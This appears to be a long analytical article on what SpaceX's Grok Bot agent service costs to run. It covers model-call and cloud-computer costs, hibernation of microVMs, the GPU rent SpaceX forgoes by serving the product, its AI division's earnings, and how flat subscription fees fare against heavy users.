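A chatbot can use more computation on one answer than an agent uses on a short task. Suppose a Bot looks up a meeting time and adds it to a calendar in five steps, starting from 20,000 tokens and adding 2,000 per step. With caching, this would cost about 12 cents at Grok 4.7 rates. A chatbot that reads 100,000 tokens of documents in one call and generates 10,000 tokens of reasoning and text would cost 26 cents, more than twice as much.

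Energy estimates are also consistent with a chatbot answer using more computation than an agent's task. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites an estimate of 33.8 watt-hours for a long GPT-5 answer with heavy reasoning, about 100 times the average for a ChatGPT query. *AgentStop* (2026) measured agents running on consumer devices and found that a failed attempt to answer a question from the web used about 0.35 watt-hours, roughly the same as an average ChatGPT query. The agent ran on a small model that fits on a personal computer, so the comparison isn't a fair one, but the figures show that an agent's loop need not use much energy.

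However, an errand is cheap only if its context is short. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues studied, the model reread about 119,000 cached tokens in the median step. Two such steps would cost about 12 cents at Grok 4.7 rates, as much as the whole five-step errand in a fresh chat. A small request like "Move that meeting to three" may therefore cost more in a chat that has been running since August than in a new one.

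Some chatbots also run an agent loop, as when they research a question by searching the web, reading the results and searching again. ChatGPT's Deep Research feature could take up to 30 minutes per question, and Kim and colleagues report that OpenAI limited Plus subscribers to 25 such questions every 30 days.

So a single agent task does not always need more computation than a single chatbot answer. The stronger reason to expect a Bot's owner to use more is that the work can repeat so often. If the five-step errand became a routine that ran every 15 minutes, it would cost about $11 a day at Grok 4.7 rates. A chatbot user would need 43 of the long research answers a day to match that. The $11 also excludes the machine time that a Bot needs and a simple chatbot reply does not.

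## What a persistent cloud computer adds to the cost

SpaceX has to provide the cloud computers on which Bots work, as well as the servers that run the model. At retail prices, a small cloud computer running continuously costs about $73 a month, more than twice the price of a Premium plan. SpaceX avoids much of that expense by putting idle computers to sleep. Model calls probably cost far more than the computer for people who give their Bots a lot of work, but the computer may cost as much or more for very light users, or those whose Bots check something every few minutes.

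### What a virtual machine occupies

A virtual machine is a share of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer, with its own operating system. One server can hold hundreds of them. According to SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot security FAQ*, each Grok Bot user gets a small virtual machine called a Firecracker microVM, with its own memory and kernel, the core of the operating system. *Tide* (2026) explains that agent companies favour this design because a server holds agents that belong to many customers, and programs that share a kernel are not separated strongly enough.

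The machine uses processor time, memory, disk space and network capacity. It needs the processor only while a program is doing something, so the server can run other machines the rest of the time. An open browser and its pages stay in memory even when nobody is clicking, and files and saved logins take up disk space even when the machine is off. The machine uses network capacity only when it sends or receives data. When it is idle, its owner therefore pays mostly for memory and disk space.

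SpaceX hasn't published the size of its machines. Daily Dose of Data Science relays one user's report of a machine with about eight virtual processors, 16 GB of memory, a disk of around 100 GB and no GPU. The machine has little use for a GPU because the model runs elsewhere.

### Persistent, temporary and local machines

Many agents work in a temporary sandbox, a machine that the provider deletes after the task. The provider then has nothing to store, but the next task starts without files or logins. Google Cloud's *Agent-optimized development* describes how coding agents can lose their machine while waiting for a person to review something. Google's solution is to suspend the machine instead.

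When an agent runs on the user's laptop, the provider pays only for the model calls, because the user has already paid for the processor, memory and disk. But the laptop has to stay on and online, which is impractical for jobs that take hours. A Bot can run commands on its user's computer with permission, but it still has its cloud computer.

Grok Bot's computer is persistent because files, browser sessions and logins carry over between tasks. It doesn't have to run all the time, and SpaceX doesn't save everything on it. According to SpaceXAI's *Use the computer and apps*, updates can replace the whole computer and remove installed programs, and the saved copy leaves out some bulky project folders that a Bot can reinstall. Both reduce the amount of stored data.

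### One computer per account, not per Bot

SpaceXAI's launch announcement on Cursor's forum said that an account's Bots share one computer and that each gets its own screen. But SpaceX's wording elsewhere has led people to think that every Bot has a separate machine. In September, xAI wrote that each Bot "has its own computer", and eWeek had reported much the same at launch.

SpaceXAI's *Frequently asked questions*, updated on 12 November, still describes the computer as assigned "per user, not per Bot", and its *Grok Bot security*, updated on 23 November, specifies one microVM per team member. Even a Bot shared by a team usually works on the computer of whoever is chatting with it. A company that wants a separate machine for a job has to create another Cursor user.

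Because an account's Bots share one computer, an account with eight Bots needs only one disk and one operating system. Running eight small machines continuously would cost about $584 a month at retail, compared with $73 for one. If the machines sleep when idle, the saving depends on whether the Bots work at the same time. Suppose each Bot works for an hour a day. If all eight work during the same hour, the shared computer runs for one hour, while eight separate computers would run for eight hours in total. If the Bots take turns, the shared computer also runs for eight hours, and sharing saves little except storage.

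Eight open browsers also need more memory than one, so a busy account may need a larger machine or have to accept slower performance. Sharing a computer doesn't reduce the cost of model calls, which still grows in proportion to the number of Bots, so the computer's share of the total cost tends to fall as an account adds Bots.

### The cost of a month

The monthly cost of a machine has a running part and an idle part:

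$$\text{Cost} = H_{\text{run}} \times r + H_{\text{idle}} \times (d + m)$$

Here *H* is the number of hours the machine spends in each state, *r* is the hourly rate while it runs, *d* is the hourly cost of its disk storage, and *m* is the hourly cost of any memory that stays reserved for it. The formula leaves out network charges.

Rebyte, which rents computers for agents, lists a price of $0.10 an hour while a task is running and nothing while the machine is paused. The example below uses that running rate for a small machine with 4 GB of memory and a 20 GB disk. It assumes that storage costs $0.10 per gigabyte a month, memory makes up a quarter of the hourly rate, and a month has 730 hours.

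| | Running | Idle memory | Idle storage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always running | $73.00 | none | none | $73.00 |
| Idle 90% of the time, memory still reserved | $7.30 | $16.43 | $1.80 | $25.53 |
| Suspended 90% of the time | $7.30 | none | $2.16 | $9.46 |

Suspension cuts the bill by 87%. Without it, reserved memory would be the largest part of the cost of a mostly idle machine. Storage costs slightly more for the suspended machine because the disk also holds the contents of its memory.

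A machine as large as the one in the user's report would cost more. At an assumed $0.40 an hour, it would cost $292 a month if it ran all the time and about $40 if it were suspended 90% of the time.

If each of the 800,000 weekly users in early October had a small machine that ran constantly, the machines would cost $58 million a month at Rebyte's retail rate. At $30 each, those users would pay $24 million a month. Suspending the machines 90% of the time would reduce their cost to about $7.6 million. SpaceX probably pays less than retail, but the gap between $58 million and $24 million is large enough to explain why it wouldn't leave the machines running.

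Storage also continues for people no longer in the weekly count. Someone who tried a Bot once in August and still has a plan presumably still has files on a saved disk.

### How Grok Bot's computers sleep

Grok Bot suspends idle machines. Its security documentation says "Idle computers hibernate automatically" and adds that hibernation is not deletion. There was also evidence of this during the beta, when a support reply in the Cursor forum thread *Grok Bot Computers / local-exec keeps dropping while Mac mini stays on* traced a bug to what happened when a Bot's cloud environment went idle. SpaceX has not said how long a computer must be idle before it hibernates, or what it costs to keep one hibernating.

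To suspend a virtual machine, the server stops the machine's virtual processor, copies its memory to disk and gives the freed memory to another virtual machine. Resuming reverses this, and programs continue where they left off. SpaceX promises in its documentation that files and browser sessions survive, but doesn't say whether hibernation preserves every open program.

Saving and restoring a machine also costs money. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) compared different waiting times before an idle machine is put to sleep, using Amazon's prices for one type of microVM. Shorter waits reduced the cost of idle time but required saving and restoring the machine's memory more often. An ideal system could cut the total to a third of what an always-on machine costs.

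The waiting time matters a lot for short tasks. In *Held While Waiting*, Sreenivasa (2026) measured customer-service agents on Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for hosting agents. A conversation lasted 33 seconds on average, but the service kept its machine reserved for another 15 minutes unless the customer's software closed it. The same conversations held 28 times as many machines when the software didn't close them promptly as when it did.

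A frequent routine can stop a machine from sleeping. Laravel, which hosts web applications, warns customers that a task that runs every five minutes will keep a machine awake if the sleep timer is also five minutes. Similarly, a Bot that checks a website every 15 minutes would keep its computer running constantly if the computer waits 15 minutes before hibernating.

Some routines may not need the computer. Cursor's servers call remote connected apps, so a Bot could check a connected Gmail account without opening a browser. SpaceX hasn't said whether the computer wakes up anyway. Ma writes in *What we've learned building cloud agents* that in Cursor's older coding agents, the program that runs the loop is separate from the machine, so Cursor can manage the two independently. If Cursor built Grok Bot the same way, a routine that uses only connected apps could cost little beyond the model calls.

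### Packing many users onto one server

Even when awake, an agent's computer spends most of its time waiting for the model. In Sreenivasa's measurements, an agent waited a median of 2.7 seconds for each reply and then computed for an estimated 5 to 40 milliseconds. At any moment, only 2 to 15 of every 1,000 reserved machines were using a processor.

A provider can therefore promise more processor capacity than a server has, because few machines will need it at once. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek does this with the machines on which it trains agents. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) reports that about 90% of them use no more than 5% of the processor capacity they request, and that one server has run at least 800 microVMs reliably. At Rebyte's rate, 800 running machines would bring in $80 an hour from a single server. A provider that fits many machines on each server could pay much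 less per machine than the retail price.

Memory limits how many machines can share a host more than the processor does. If those 800 machines each had the 16 GB in the user's report and used all of it, they would need 12.8 terabytes. They can share a smaller amount only while most of them leave much of their memory unused, but microVMs tend to keep memory allocated after they no longer need it. DeepSeek found that this limits how many it can fit on a host, especially because some stay in use for a long time.

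Several research systems try to get around the limit. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) moves an agent's memory to disk while the agent waits for the model, then restores it just before the next action. It completed 3.8 to 10 times as much work on the same hardware as a system that reserved each agent's full allocation. *TenonAgent* (2026) reports that every task in its tests succeeded even when the agents' combined memory needs reached 8.6 times what was available. These are test results, and SpaceX hasn't said how many users it puts on each machine.

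Grok Bot uses microVMs, so an argument against containers by the coding-agent company Cognition (2026) doesn't count against it. Cognition argues that only virtual machines can be suspended reliably, and that containers, a lighter alternative that shares the server's kernel, have to keep using computing power to stay alive. The second claim is too strong, because Li and colleagues saved and restored containers.

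### When the processor becomes the bottleneck

Sreenivasa's agents mostly looked up and changed customer records, which takes very little computing, but other agents run programs that keep a processor busy. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for five kinds of agent, in which work outside the model took up to 88% of the total time. A chemistry agent that calculated the shapes of large molecules was among the slowest. For a coding agent, that share was 25% to 38% on one system and up to 65% on another, where a faster GPU shortened the model's part of the work.

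Those figures are shares of time, and an hour of processor time costs much less than an hour of GPU time. While one agent's processor works, the GPU can answer other users' requests. But slow processor work keeps the agent's computer running longer, and the model's cache may expire in the meantime. The agents in the study also used models with at most 32 billion parameters, small by 2026 standards, on hardware that the researchers ran themselves.

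An office Bot's computing needs are probably between those of an agent that changes database records and one that compiles large programs. Opening web pages takes more processor time and memory than the first task, but much less than the second. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* found that agents' processors were idle more than 80% of the time and their memory more than half the time.

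A rise in memory prices would raise the machine's cost by a smaller percentage. If memory makes up a quarter of the hourly rate and its price doubles, the monthly cost of a small machine that always runs goes from $73 to $91, and that of one suspended 90% of the time goes from $9.46 to $11.29. A company that buys its own servers pays more when it next orders some, while one that rents pays more only when its supplier raises rates. Li and colleagues found that rates for Fargate, an Amazon service that rents out processors and memory, had stayed fairly flat over the year to October 2026. Servers that run models also need a lot of memory, so a rise in its price would add to the cost of model calls too.

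### The computer against the model calls

For a single job of any length, the computer is a small expense. Suppose the 40-step job, which costs $1.45 in model calls with full caching, takes ten minutes and the computer keeps running for another 15. Those 25 minutes cost about 4 cents at Rebyte's rate, or 3% of the cost of the calls. Sreenivasa similarly found that computing cost a few per cent of the token bill.

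Over a month, the comparison depends more on the pattern of use. The table uses Grok 4.7's developer prices and the small machine from the earlier example. It assumes 22 working days, with an errand taking one minute and a 40-step job taking ten, and that the machine stays running for 15 minutes after each. We use AgentCore's default of 15 minutes because Grok Bot's own delay before sleep is unknown.

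| Use | Model calls | Cloud computer |
|---|---|---|
| One 5-step errand each working day | $2.60 | $3.00 |
| One 40-step job each working day | $32 | $3.30 |
| Ten 40-step jobs each working day | $318 | $11 |
| A one-call check every 15 minutes, day and night | $38 to $126 | $73 |

For a user who gives a Bot one short errand a day, the cloud computer costs about as much as the model calls, and most of the computer's cost is storage. Neither cost is a problem for SpaceX if that user pays $30 a month. For anyone who regularly gives a Bot long jobs, the model calls cost far more than the computer.

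The frequent check is the exception, because the computer costs more than the model calls if the model's cache lasts from one check to the next. Each check uses few tokens, but the checks come too often for the computer to sleep. If the computer hibernated after five minutes instead, and each check took one minute, the computer's cost would fall to about $31. A second Bot with a similar routine would add model calls but almost no computer time, because the computer is already running.

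Actual heavy users resemble the third row of the table. The Ultra subscriber whose two days of tokens would cost at least $210 at Grok 4.7 rates could have run a small computer for those 48 hours for $4.80. Even a computer at $0.40 an hour would have cost about $19. In another forum thread, *Is Grok Bot usage separate from Cursor plan?*, a Cursor Pro subscriber who had just started using Grok Bot saw $69.94 of usage on the dashboard after one day, which would almost pay for a small computer for a month.

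These comparisons use retail prices on both sides, and SpaceX's real costs could be lower for either. The computer makes up a larger share of the cost when the model is cheaper, and Grok Bot can choose a different model for each task. When Li and colleagues ran agents on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of demanding command-line tasks, processors and memory made up 16.4% of the total cost with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, 33.5% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2% with GPT-6 Luna. These percentages are probably too high for Grok Bot, because the tasks need more computing than most office work.

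Falling token prices could also make computers a larger share of SpaceX's costs. Li and colleagues compared models that passed at least half of an earlier version of the benchmark. The cheapest of those released in November 2025 cost $4.50 per million tokens, while the cheapest released in July 2026 cost 11 cents. Computers' share of costs would grow if SpaceX used such savings to do the same work for less, but model calls could remain the main expense if it used them to give Bots better models or longer jobs.

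SpaceX's pricing also suggests that model calls are the larger cost. It measures trial use by agent steps and tokens, and its documentation for paying users refers to what a task costs "per token". Cursor's plans and billing page lists no charge for machine hours. A reply in *Grok Bot Ultra users* listed browser use among the work that Grok Bot bills for, but that could mean only the tokens needed to read web pages and screenshots.

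This is only indirect evidence, because a seller can recover the cost of machines through the price of tokens. Rebyte, by contrast, passes on model costs without a markup and charges for the computer by the hour. If SpaceX measures only steps and tokens, a Bot that wakes its computer every few minutes could use a lot of machine time but little of its owner's weekly allowance.

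## Computing capacity that SpaceX could rent out instead

Developer prices and retail machine rates are only proxies for what Grok Bot costs SpaceX. The company runs its own data centres and can rent their GPUs to other AI companies, so it may be giving up rent on the GPUs it uses for Grok Bot. Whether Grok Bot is profitable can depend on whether that lost rent counts as a cost.

### Three meanings of cost

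When Musk called the cost of serving Grok Bot too high, he didn't say which kind of cost he meant.

He could have meant the cash that SpaceX spends to run the service, for example on electricity, staff and other companies' models. He could also have been including depreciation, the accounting charge that spreads the price of GPUs SpaceX has already bought over the years it expects to use them. That charge is the same whether a GPU is busy or idle, so Grok Bot's share depends on how SpaceX divides it among its products. The remaining possibility is opportunity cost, the income SpaceX gives up by using a GPU for Grok Bot instead of renting it out.

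The table shows an example for one GPU over a month. It assumes that the GPU and its share of the building cost $50,000, that SpaceX spreads this cost over five years, and that the GPU and its cooling draw 2 kilowatts at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The rent is what Google pays SpaceX.

| Meaning of cost | One GPU for a month |
|---|---|
| Cash for electricity | $102 |
| Accounting charge | $833 |
| Rent given up | $8,364 |

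If Grok Bot's subscribers paid $3,000 a month for the work this GPU does, SpaceX could report a monthly profit of about $2,100 after electricity and depreciation, but its revenue would be $5,400 lower than if it had rented the GPU to Google.

Depreciation alone can turn a profit into a loss. SpaceX's AI division had an operating loss of $1.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the company's transcript of its August earnings call (SpaceX, 2026). The division earned $1.1 billion by adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit that leaves out depreciation and some other expenses. The gap was wider for the whole company in the third quarter, when operating income was $2.8 billion and adjusted EBITDA was $8.8 billion, according to *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026).

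"Serving" a product usually refers to the first two kinds of cost, and "unsustainably" suggests a product that loses money. But 12 days earlier Musk had told analysts that other companies were pressing SpaceX for computing capacity, so he may well have been thinking of the rent SpaceX was giving up. In that case, Grok Bot could cover its expenses and still be a less profitable use of the GPUs than renting them out.

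### The AI division's third quarter

The division made an operating profit of $431 million on revenue of $7.56 billion, Osmonbekov reported from SpaceX's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A year earlier, it had lost $1.7 billion on revenue of $813 million.

It also spent $16.4 billion on chips, buildings and other long-lived equipment, 84% of SpaceX's $19.6 billion in total capital spending. Most of that spending does not reduce the quarter's profit, because SpaceX will record it as depreciation over several years. A division can therefore report a profit while spending more than twice its revenue on equipment.

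In August, SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, told analysts to expect capital spending in each of the next two quarters to be about the same as the second quarter's $18.4 billion. By October, the company expected to spend $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter, according to 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

None of this shows much about Grok Bot, which had been on sale for only seven weeks when the quarter ended. The division earns most of its revenue by renting out computing capacity, so it could have made a profit even if Grok Bot lost a lot of money.

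### How much of the revenue is rent

SpaceX does not publish a separate figure for leasing. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reports from the filing that advertising brought in $538 million and "solutions and infrastructure", which combines leases with subscriptions to Grok and Cursor, brought in the other $7.02 billion. SpaceX attributed the growth mainly to new leasing agreements, the purchase of Cursor, and wider use of Grok.

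The filing also attributes 34.5% of SpaceX's total revenue to a "Customer B" that rents computing power. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's source identified this customer as Anthropic. Since SpaceX's total revenue was $14.6 billion, Customer B paid about $5.0 billion, or two-thirds of the AI division's revenue.

Google paid much less than Anthropic. Only two customers each accounted for more than 10% of SpaceX's revenue, Anthropic and what seems to be a group of government agencies, according to 杨 (2026), in *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3*. Google must therefore have paid less than $1.5 billion. Together, Anthropic and Google brought in between $5.0 billion and $6.5 billion, or 67% to 86% of the division's revenue. The $2.0 billion of "solutions and infrastructure" revenue that did not come from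 Anthropic included all the revenue from Google, any smaller tenants, Cursor, and Grok and X subscriptions.

The rents were still well below their full level. Google paid a reduced fee until the end of September and its full fee of $920 million a month from October. Anthropic's payments rise to about $3.1 billion a month from December. At those rates, the two tenants would pay more in two months than the whole division earned in the third quarter. By comparison, 800,000 Grok Bot users at $30 each would pay $24 million a month.

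Both tenants can cancel early, however. Stanciuc puts the Anthropic contracts at up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but Anthropic can cancel with 90 days' notice from early 2027. Google has a similar right after 31 December 2026, and so does SpaceX, according to Dallas Express. News reports valued the Google contract at about $30 billion, which is 33 months at the full fee. Cape Fear Advisors objected in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (2026) that the contract commits Google to much less. If Google gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay the full fee for about six months, or $5.5 billion.

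### What Musk said about dividing the capacity

On the October earnings call, Musk said that SpaceX aims to split its computing capacity "50-50" between its own products and its tenants, according to Osmonbekov. In August, he expected training new versions of Grok to take perhaps 10% of SpaceX's capacity. If both numbers hold, about 40% would be left to run Grok, Cursor's models, the AI features on X, and Grok Bot.

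He also said that Grok Bot "may end up being what uses most" of the AI division's computing capacity. Taken literally, this conflicts with an even split, because Grok Bot would need more than half the capacity. He may have meant most of the half that SpaceX keeps, or that the split will change if Grok Bot keeps growing. Either way, he seems to expect Grok Bot to use a very large number of GPUs, which is hard to reconcile with its present revenue unless he also expects that revenue to grow a lot or costs to fall a lot.

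Musk described the rental market as very strong. He said that SpaceX was "hounded relentlessly" by companies looking for capacity, and that they were renewing contracts at a higher rent per watt of the equipment's electric power. He then told analysts that a six-month payback period, the time equipment takes to earn back its price, was "not impossible" for computing capacity next year. In August, Johnsen had put the payback period for new equipment at less than one year, so short that the purchases were "almost like" an everyday cost of sales.

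Six months is roughly consistent with other numbers, though it sounds extreme. In its October instalment, Cape Fear Advisors estimated that SpaceX would have to spend at least $225 billion in 2027 to reach its new target of 13 gigawatts. SpaceX expected to end 2026 with a little over 2 gigawatts, so the estimate implies about $20 per added watt. Musk had guessed in August that Nvidia's newest chips, called Rubin, would bring in $30 to $50 per watt. If he meant per year, revenue would match the purchase price after five to eight months. This check is rough because it relies on Musk's guess and counts revenue before running costs. It also measures time from when the equipment begins to earn revenue, and Cape Fear Advisors stresses that SpaceX has to pay for capacity well before that.

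### A GPU-hour as a yardstick

The Google contract gives the clearest price for renting out a GPU. The fee is $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, along with processors, memory and related parts, according to SpaceX's SEC filing, as quoted in Tesla North's *SpaceX Signs Massive $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google For AI* (2026). Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026) reports the same terms.

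Anthropic's first contract was much cheaper. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month for roughly 325,000 GPUs. The table shows each contract's price per GPU-hour, based on a 730-hour month, and how much GPU time a Grok Bot subscription would buy at that price.

| | Anthropic, first contract | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Rent per GPU per month | $3,846 | $8,364 |
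| Rent per GPU-hour | $5.27 | $11.46 |
| GPU time for $30 | 5.7 hours | 2.6 hours |
| GPU time for $200 | 38 hours | 17 hours |

The two deals were only weeks apart, so rising market prices probably don't explain the whole difference. Anthropic may have rented older chips or got a discount for renting so many. Google's rate is probably the better guide to what a new tenant would pay, especially if contracts are renewing at higher prices.

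An agent that is supposed to be always on can need as little as 2.6 GPU-hours a month because no Bot needs a whole GPU to itself. A server that runs a language model processes many users' requests together, and a large model usually runs on several GPUs that all of those users share. A Bot also needs no GPU time while it waits for a web page or for its owner.

Suppose that a group of eight GPUs can handle 200 Bots at once, or 25 per GPU. At Google's rate, a $30 subscription would then pay for about 65 hours of uninterrupted model calls a month, or three hours every working day. A $200 subscription would pay for about 436 hours. The 25 is invented, and the true number depends on the model's size and the length of each Bot's context. SpaceX also needs enough GPUs for the busiest hour of the day. If they were busy only half the time on average, each subscription would pay for half as many hours.

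SpaceX earns as much from a GPU running Grok Bot as from one rented to Google if the GPU serves 279 subscribers who pay $30, or 42 who pay $200. The subscribers don't all have to use it at once. At $30 each, the 800,000 users in early October would bring in as much as renting out about 2,900 GPUs, or 2.6% of the number Google rents. If Grok Bot needed more GPUs than that, SpaceX would have earned more by renting them out at Google's rate.

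The 40-step job would cost a developer $1.45 at Grok 4.7's prices, so a GPU that finished eight such jobs an hour would process about $11.60 worth of tokens, roughly what Google pays in rent. Selling tokens at those prices would bring in more than the rent only if SpaceX's GPUs finished more jobs than that.

These calculations favor Grok Bot because they count the whole subscription as its revenue, including the part that pays for Cursor and the Grok apps.

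Grok Bot would need far more subscribers to match the rental value of the share of capacity Musk predicts it will use. If it used a quarter of SpaceX's capacity at the end of 2026, or half of what SpaceX keeps for itself, it would occupy 250,000 GPUs, assuming 2 gigawatts in total and 2 kilowatts per GPU. SpaceX could rent those GPUs out for $2.1 billion a month at Google's rate. Matching that would take 70 million subscribers at $30 a month, or 10 million at $200.

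### Whether Grok Bot has to match the rent

The case for holding Grok Bot to the rental price is that a GPU can work for either a tenant or Grok Bot, and SpaceX should choose whichever brings in more. Electricity and depreciation don't affect the choice, because SpaceX presumably bears both costs either way. But Grok Bot would have to bring in somewhat more than the rent, because SpaceX also has to provide cloud computers for Bots, support hundreds of thousands of customers, and pay for calls to other companies' models, none of which it does for Google. Only revenue that SpaceX would lose without Grok Bot counts towards that amount.

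This argument holds only if somebody would rent the GPU. Quiroz-Gutierrez described the summer's leases as a way to earn money from unused capacity, and running a GPU that would otherwise be idle costs SpaceX little more than electricity. Even in a busy data centre, some idle time is hard to rent out. Google pays for GPUs continuously and would have no interest in a few thousand that are free only between midnight and six. If SpaceX keeps those GPUs for the Monday morning rush, a routine that runs on them at night uses capacity that would otherwise be worth almost nothing.

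But idle hours can absorb only limited growth. Once Grok Bot needs another thousand GPUs at its busiest hour, SpaceX has to set them aside all day, when it could have offered them to a tenant. If Musk is right about demand, it would have found one quickly. He has an interest in making demand sound strong, since SpaceX is selling capacity and raising money to build more, but Anthropic's growing payments support his claim. The GPUs also might not come from a tenant. Until SpaceX can end the Google contract, the alternative may be to use them for training Grok or running Cursor's models, and nobody outside the company knows what they would earn there.

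A second reason for SpaceX to accept less from Grok Bot than it could earn in rent is that Grok Bot's customers may stay longer than the companies renting capacity. Anthropic provides a third of SpaceX's revenue and can leave in 2027. 杨 notes that Anthropic also rents capacity from two smaller suppliers, Nscale and Lambda, and Dallas Express reports that Google called its own contract a short-term bridge. A company would find it harder to switch from Grok Bot once its Bots had spent a year learning its routines and its logins were saved on the cloud computer. The analyst Craig Moffett, quoted by EconoTimes, argues that the AI boom ultimately needs businesses outside the technology sector to pay for AI. Grok Bot sells to such businesses directly, while SpaceX's rent depends on Anthropic and Google finding enough customers of their own.

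On this view, the rent SpaceX gives up is an investment, like money spent on advertising. It pays off only if users stay when SpaceX charges what the service costs or offers less for the same price. Someone who uses Grok Bot because $30 buys far more than $30 worth of computing may leave once it doesn't. SpaceX hasn't published how many users it keeps from month to month, so there is no way to tell how good the investment is.

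The rental price could also fall, which would make it easier for Grok Bot to earn as much as SpaceX could get by renting out the capacity. SpaceX is confident that it can add 10 gigawatts next year, according to 金融界, five times what it expected to have at the end of 2026. Other suppliers are in financial trouble. Gartner, a research firm, estimates that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion by 2030 but will see at most $3.6 trillion in AI-related revenue, EconoTimes reports. Musk has predicted that most of the more than 200 "neoclouds", companies that rent out GPUs for AI, will fail or merge. Their failure could lower rents if creditors sold the GPUs cheaply, or raise rents if it stopped new data centres from opening.

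In August, Musk gave a reason to expect higher rental prices. He said that the supply of memory chips, the main limit on building AI computers, grows by about 20% a year, while demand grows by 200% or more. His estimates were offhand, but they are consistent with contracts renewing at higher prices two months later. Even if rents fall, Grok Bot may not gain much, because cheaper GPUs would also lower its rivals' costs, and SpaceX might have to pass the saving on to subscribers through lower prices or larger allowances.

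## When a flat fee fails to cover the cost of use

A Grok Bot subscription can lose money even without counting the rent SpaceX gives up. The monthly fee is fixed, but each job adds to the cost of serving the subscriber. Whether the fees cover the costs depends on how much subscribers, especially the heaviest users, use their Bots.

### Margin per user

Margin per user is what a subscriber pays in a month minus what it costs to serve that person:

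$$m = f + d - c \times u$$

Here *f* is the fee, *d* is anything the subscriber pays for on-demand usage, *u* is the amount of use, and *c* is the cost of one unit of use.

A company's profit also depends on the cost of training models, on marketing and administration, and on income from its other businesses. The AI division's third-quarter profit therefore doesn't rule out a loss on the average Grok Bot subscriber. A product can also earn a margin on every user and still make a loss if it has too few users to cover training and other fixed costs. Adding users would eventually eliminate that kind of loss, but it makes the loss bigger if the average user costs more to serve than they pay.

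The argument that Grok Bot's growth adds to its losses goes like this:

- Subscribers pay a fixed fee.
- The more they use Grok Bot, the more it costs to serve them.
- Each person is using it more.
- The cost of a task is not falling fast enough to offset the extra use.
- So the average margin shrinks, and once it is below zero, growth adds to losses.

The last step also requires assuming that the margin has fallen below zero and that new subscribers cost about as much to serve as existing ones.

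### An invented example at $30 a month

The numbers in this table are made up. They assume that the whole $30 fee pays for Grok Bot.

| | Share of users | Monthly cost per user | After use rises by half | With a $100 cap on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 80% | $5 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| Regular users | 15% | $40 | $60 | $60 |
| Heavy users | 5% | $300 | $450 | $100 |
| Average cost | | $25 | $37.50 | $20 |
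| Margin per user | | $5 | -$7.50 | $10 |

At first, SpaceX makes an average profit of $5 a month per user. It makes $25 on each light user but loses $10 on each regular user and $270 on each heavy user. Heavy users are 5% of subscribers but account for 60% of the cost.

A 20% rise in use would eliminate the margin. With 800,000 users, the service would earn $4 million a month at the initial level of use and lose $6 million a month if use rose by half. Doubling the number of users would double either figure if the mix of users stayed the same.

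The mix of users may well change. Suppose use has already risen by half and another 800,000 people join, 95% of them light users and 5% regular ones. These newcomers cost about $10 each to serve, and they turn the $6 million loss into a profit of almost $10 million. Heavy newcomers have the opposite effect. Before the rise in use, 100 subscribers bring in $500 more than they cost, and two extra heavy users are enough to eliminate that surplus.

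### Why heavy users are drawn to a flat fee

At a flat fee of $30 a month, someone whose Bots cost $300 to run gets a bargain, while someone whose errands cost $5 overpays and may cancel. Economists call this adverse selection, a term from insurance, where the people who expect to make a claim are the most eager to buy a policy. Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'* makes the same point about ChatGPT and Claude, arguing that their heaviest users get one of the best deals in technology and that the deal won't last because of them.

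A flat fee also changes what people do after they have paid. Until the allowance runs out, another job costs the subscriber nothing, so subscribers have little reason to run a routine every hour rather than every five minutes. An all-you-can-eat restaurant has the same problem, but its customers can eat only so much, while a Bot can keep working when its owner is asleep.

A flat fee also appeals to light users, because it spares them from worrying about the cost of each job, which is hard to predict even when an agent runs the same job twice. SpaceX needs these users because, in the example, their fees pay for everyone else's use.

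Raising the fee is risky because it may drive away light users, who cost less to serve. After use has risen by half, a fee of $37.50 would cover the average cost if everyone stayed. But if half the light users left, the average cost of serving the remaining subscribers would be $57.50, and SpaceX would lose an average of $20 on each of them, compared with $7.50 if it hadn't raised the fee.

### Allowances, extra charges and upgrades

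For the fixed fee, SpaceX gives each subscriber a weekly allowance, which limits how much any one person can cost. In the example, a cap of $100 a month lowers the average cost from $37.50 to $20, and 95% of subscribers never reach the cap.

The cap is still generous, since SpaceX loses $70 on every subscriber who reaches it. Only a cap of $30 would rule out a loss on any subscriber. SpaceX can still cover its costs with a higher cap if most subscribers stay well below it, so a cap limits the loss but doesn't guarantee a profit.

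Heavy users would lose more than three-quarters of their usage under the $100 cap, and some would leave. On these numbers, SpaceX would be better off without them. With the cap, 100 subscribers bring in $1,000 more than they cost, but if the five heavy users left, the other 95 would bring in $1,350 more than they cost. The main financial reason to keep the heavy users is that they might pay for what they use.

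Charging for on-demand usage is one way to get heavy users to cover the cost of serving them. A user who wants computing that costs SpaceX $450 has $350 of it left to buy after reaching the cap. If SpaceX charged 20% more than its cost, it would collect $420 and make $70, exactly enough to cover its loss on the allowance. But many people would stop at the cap instead of paying another $420.

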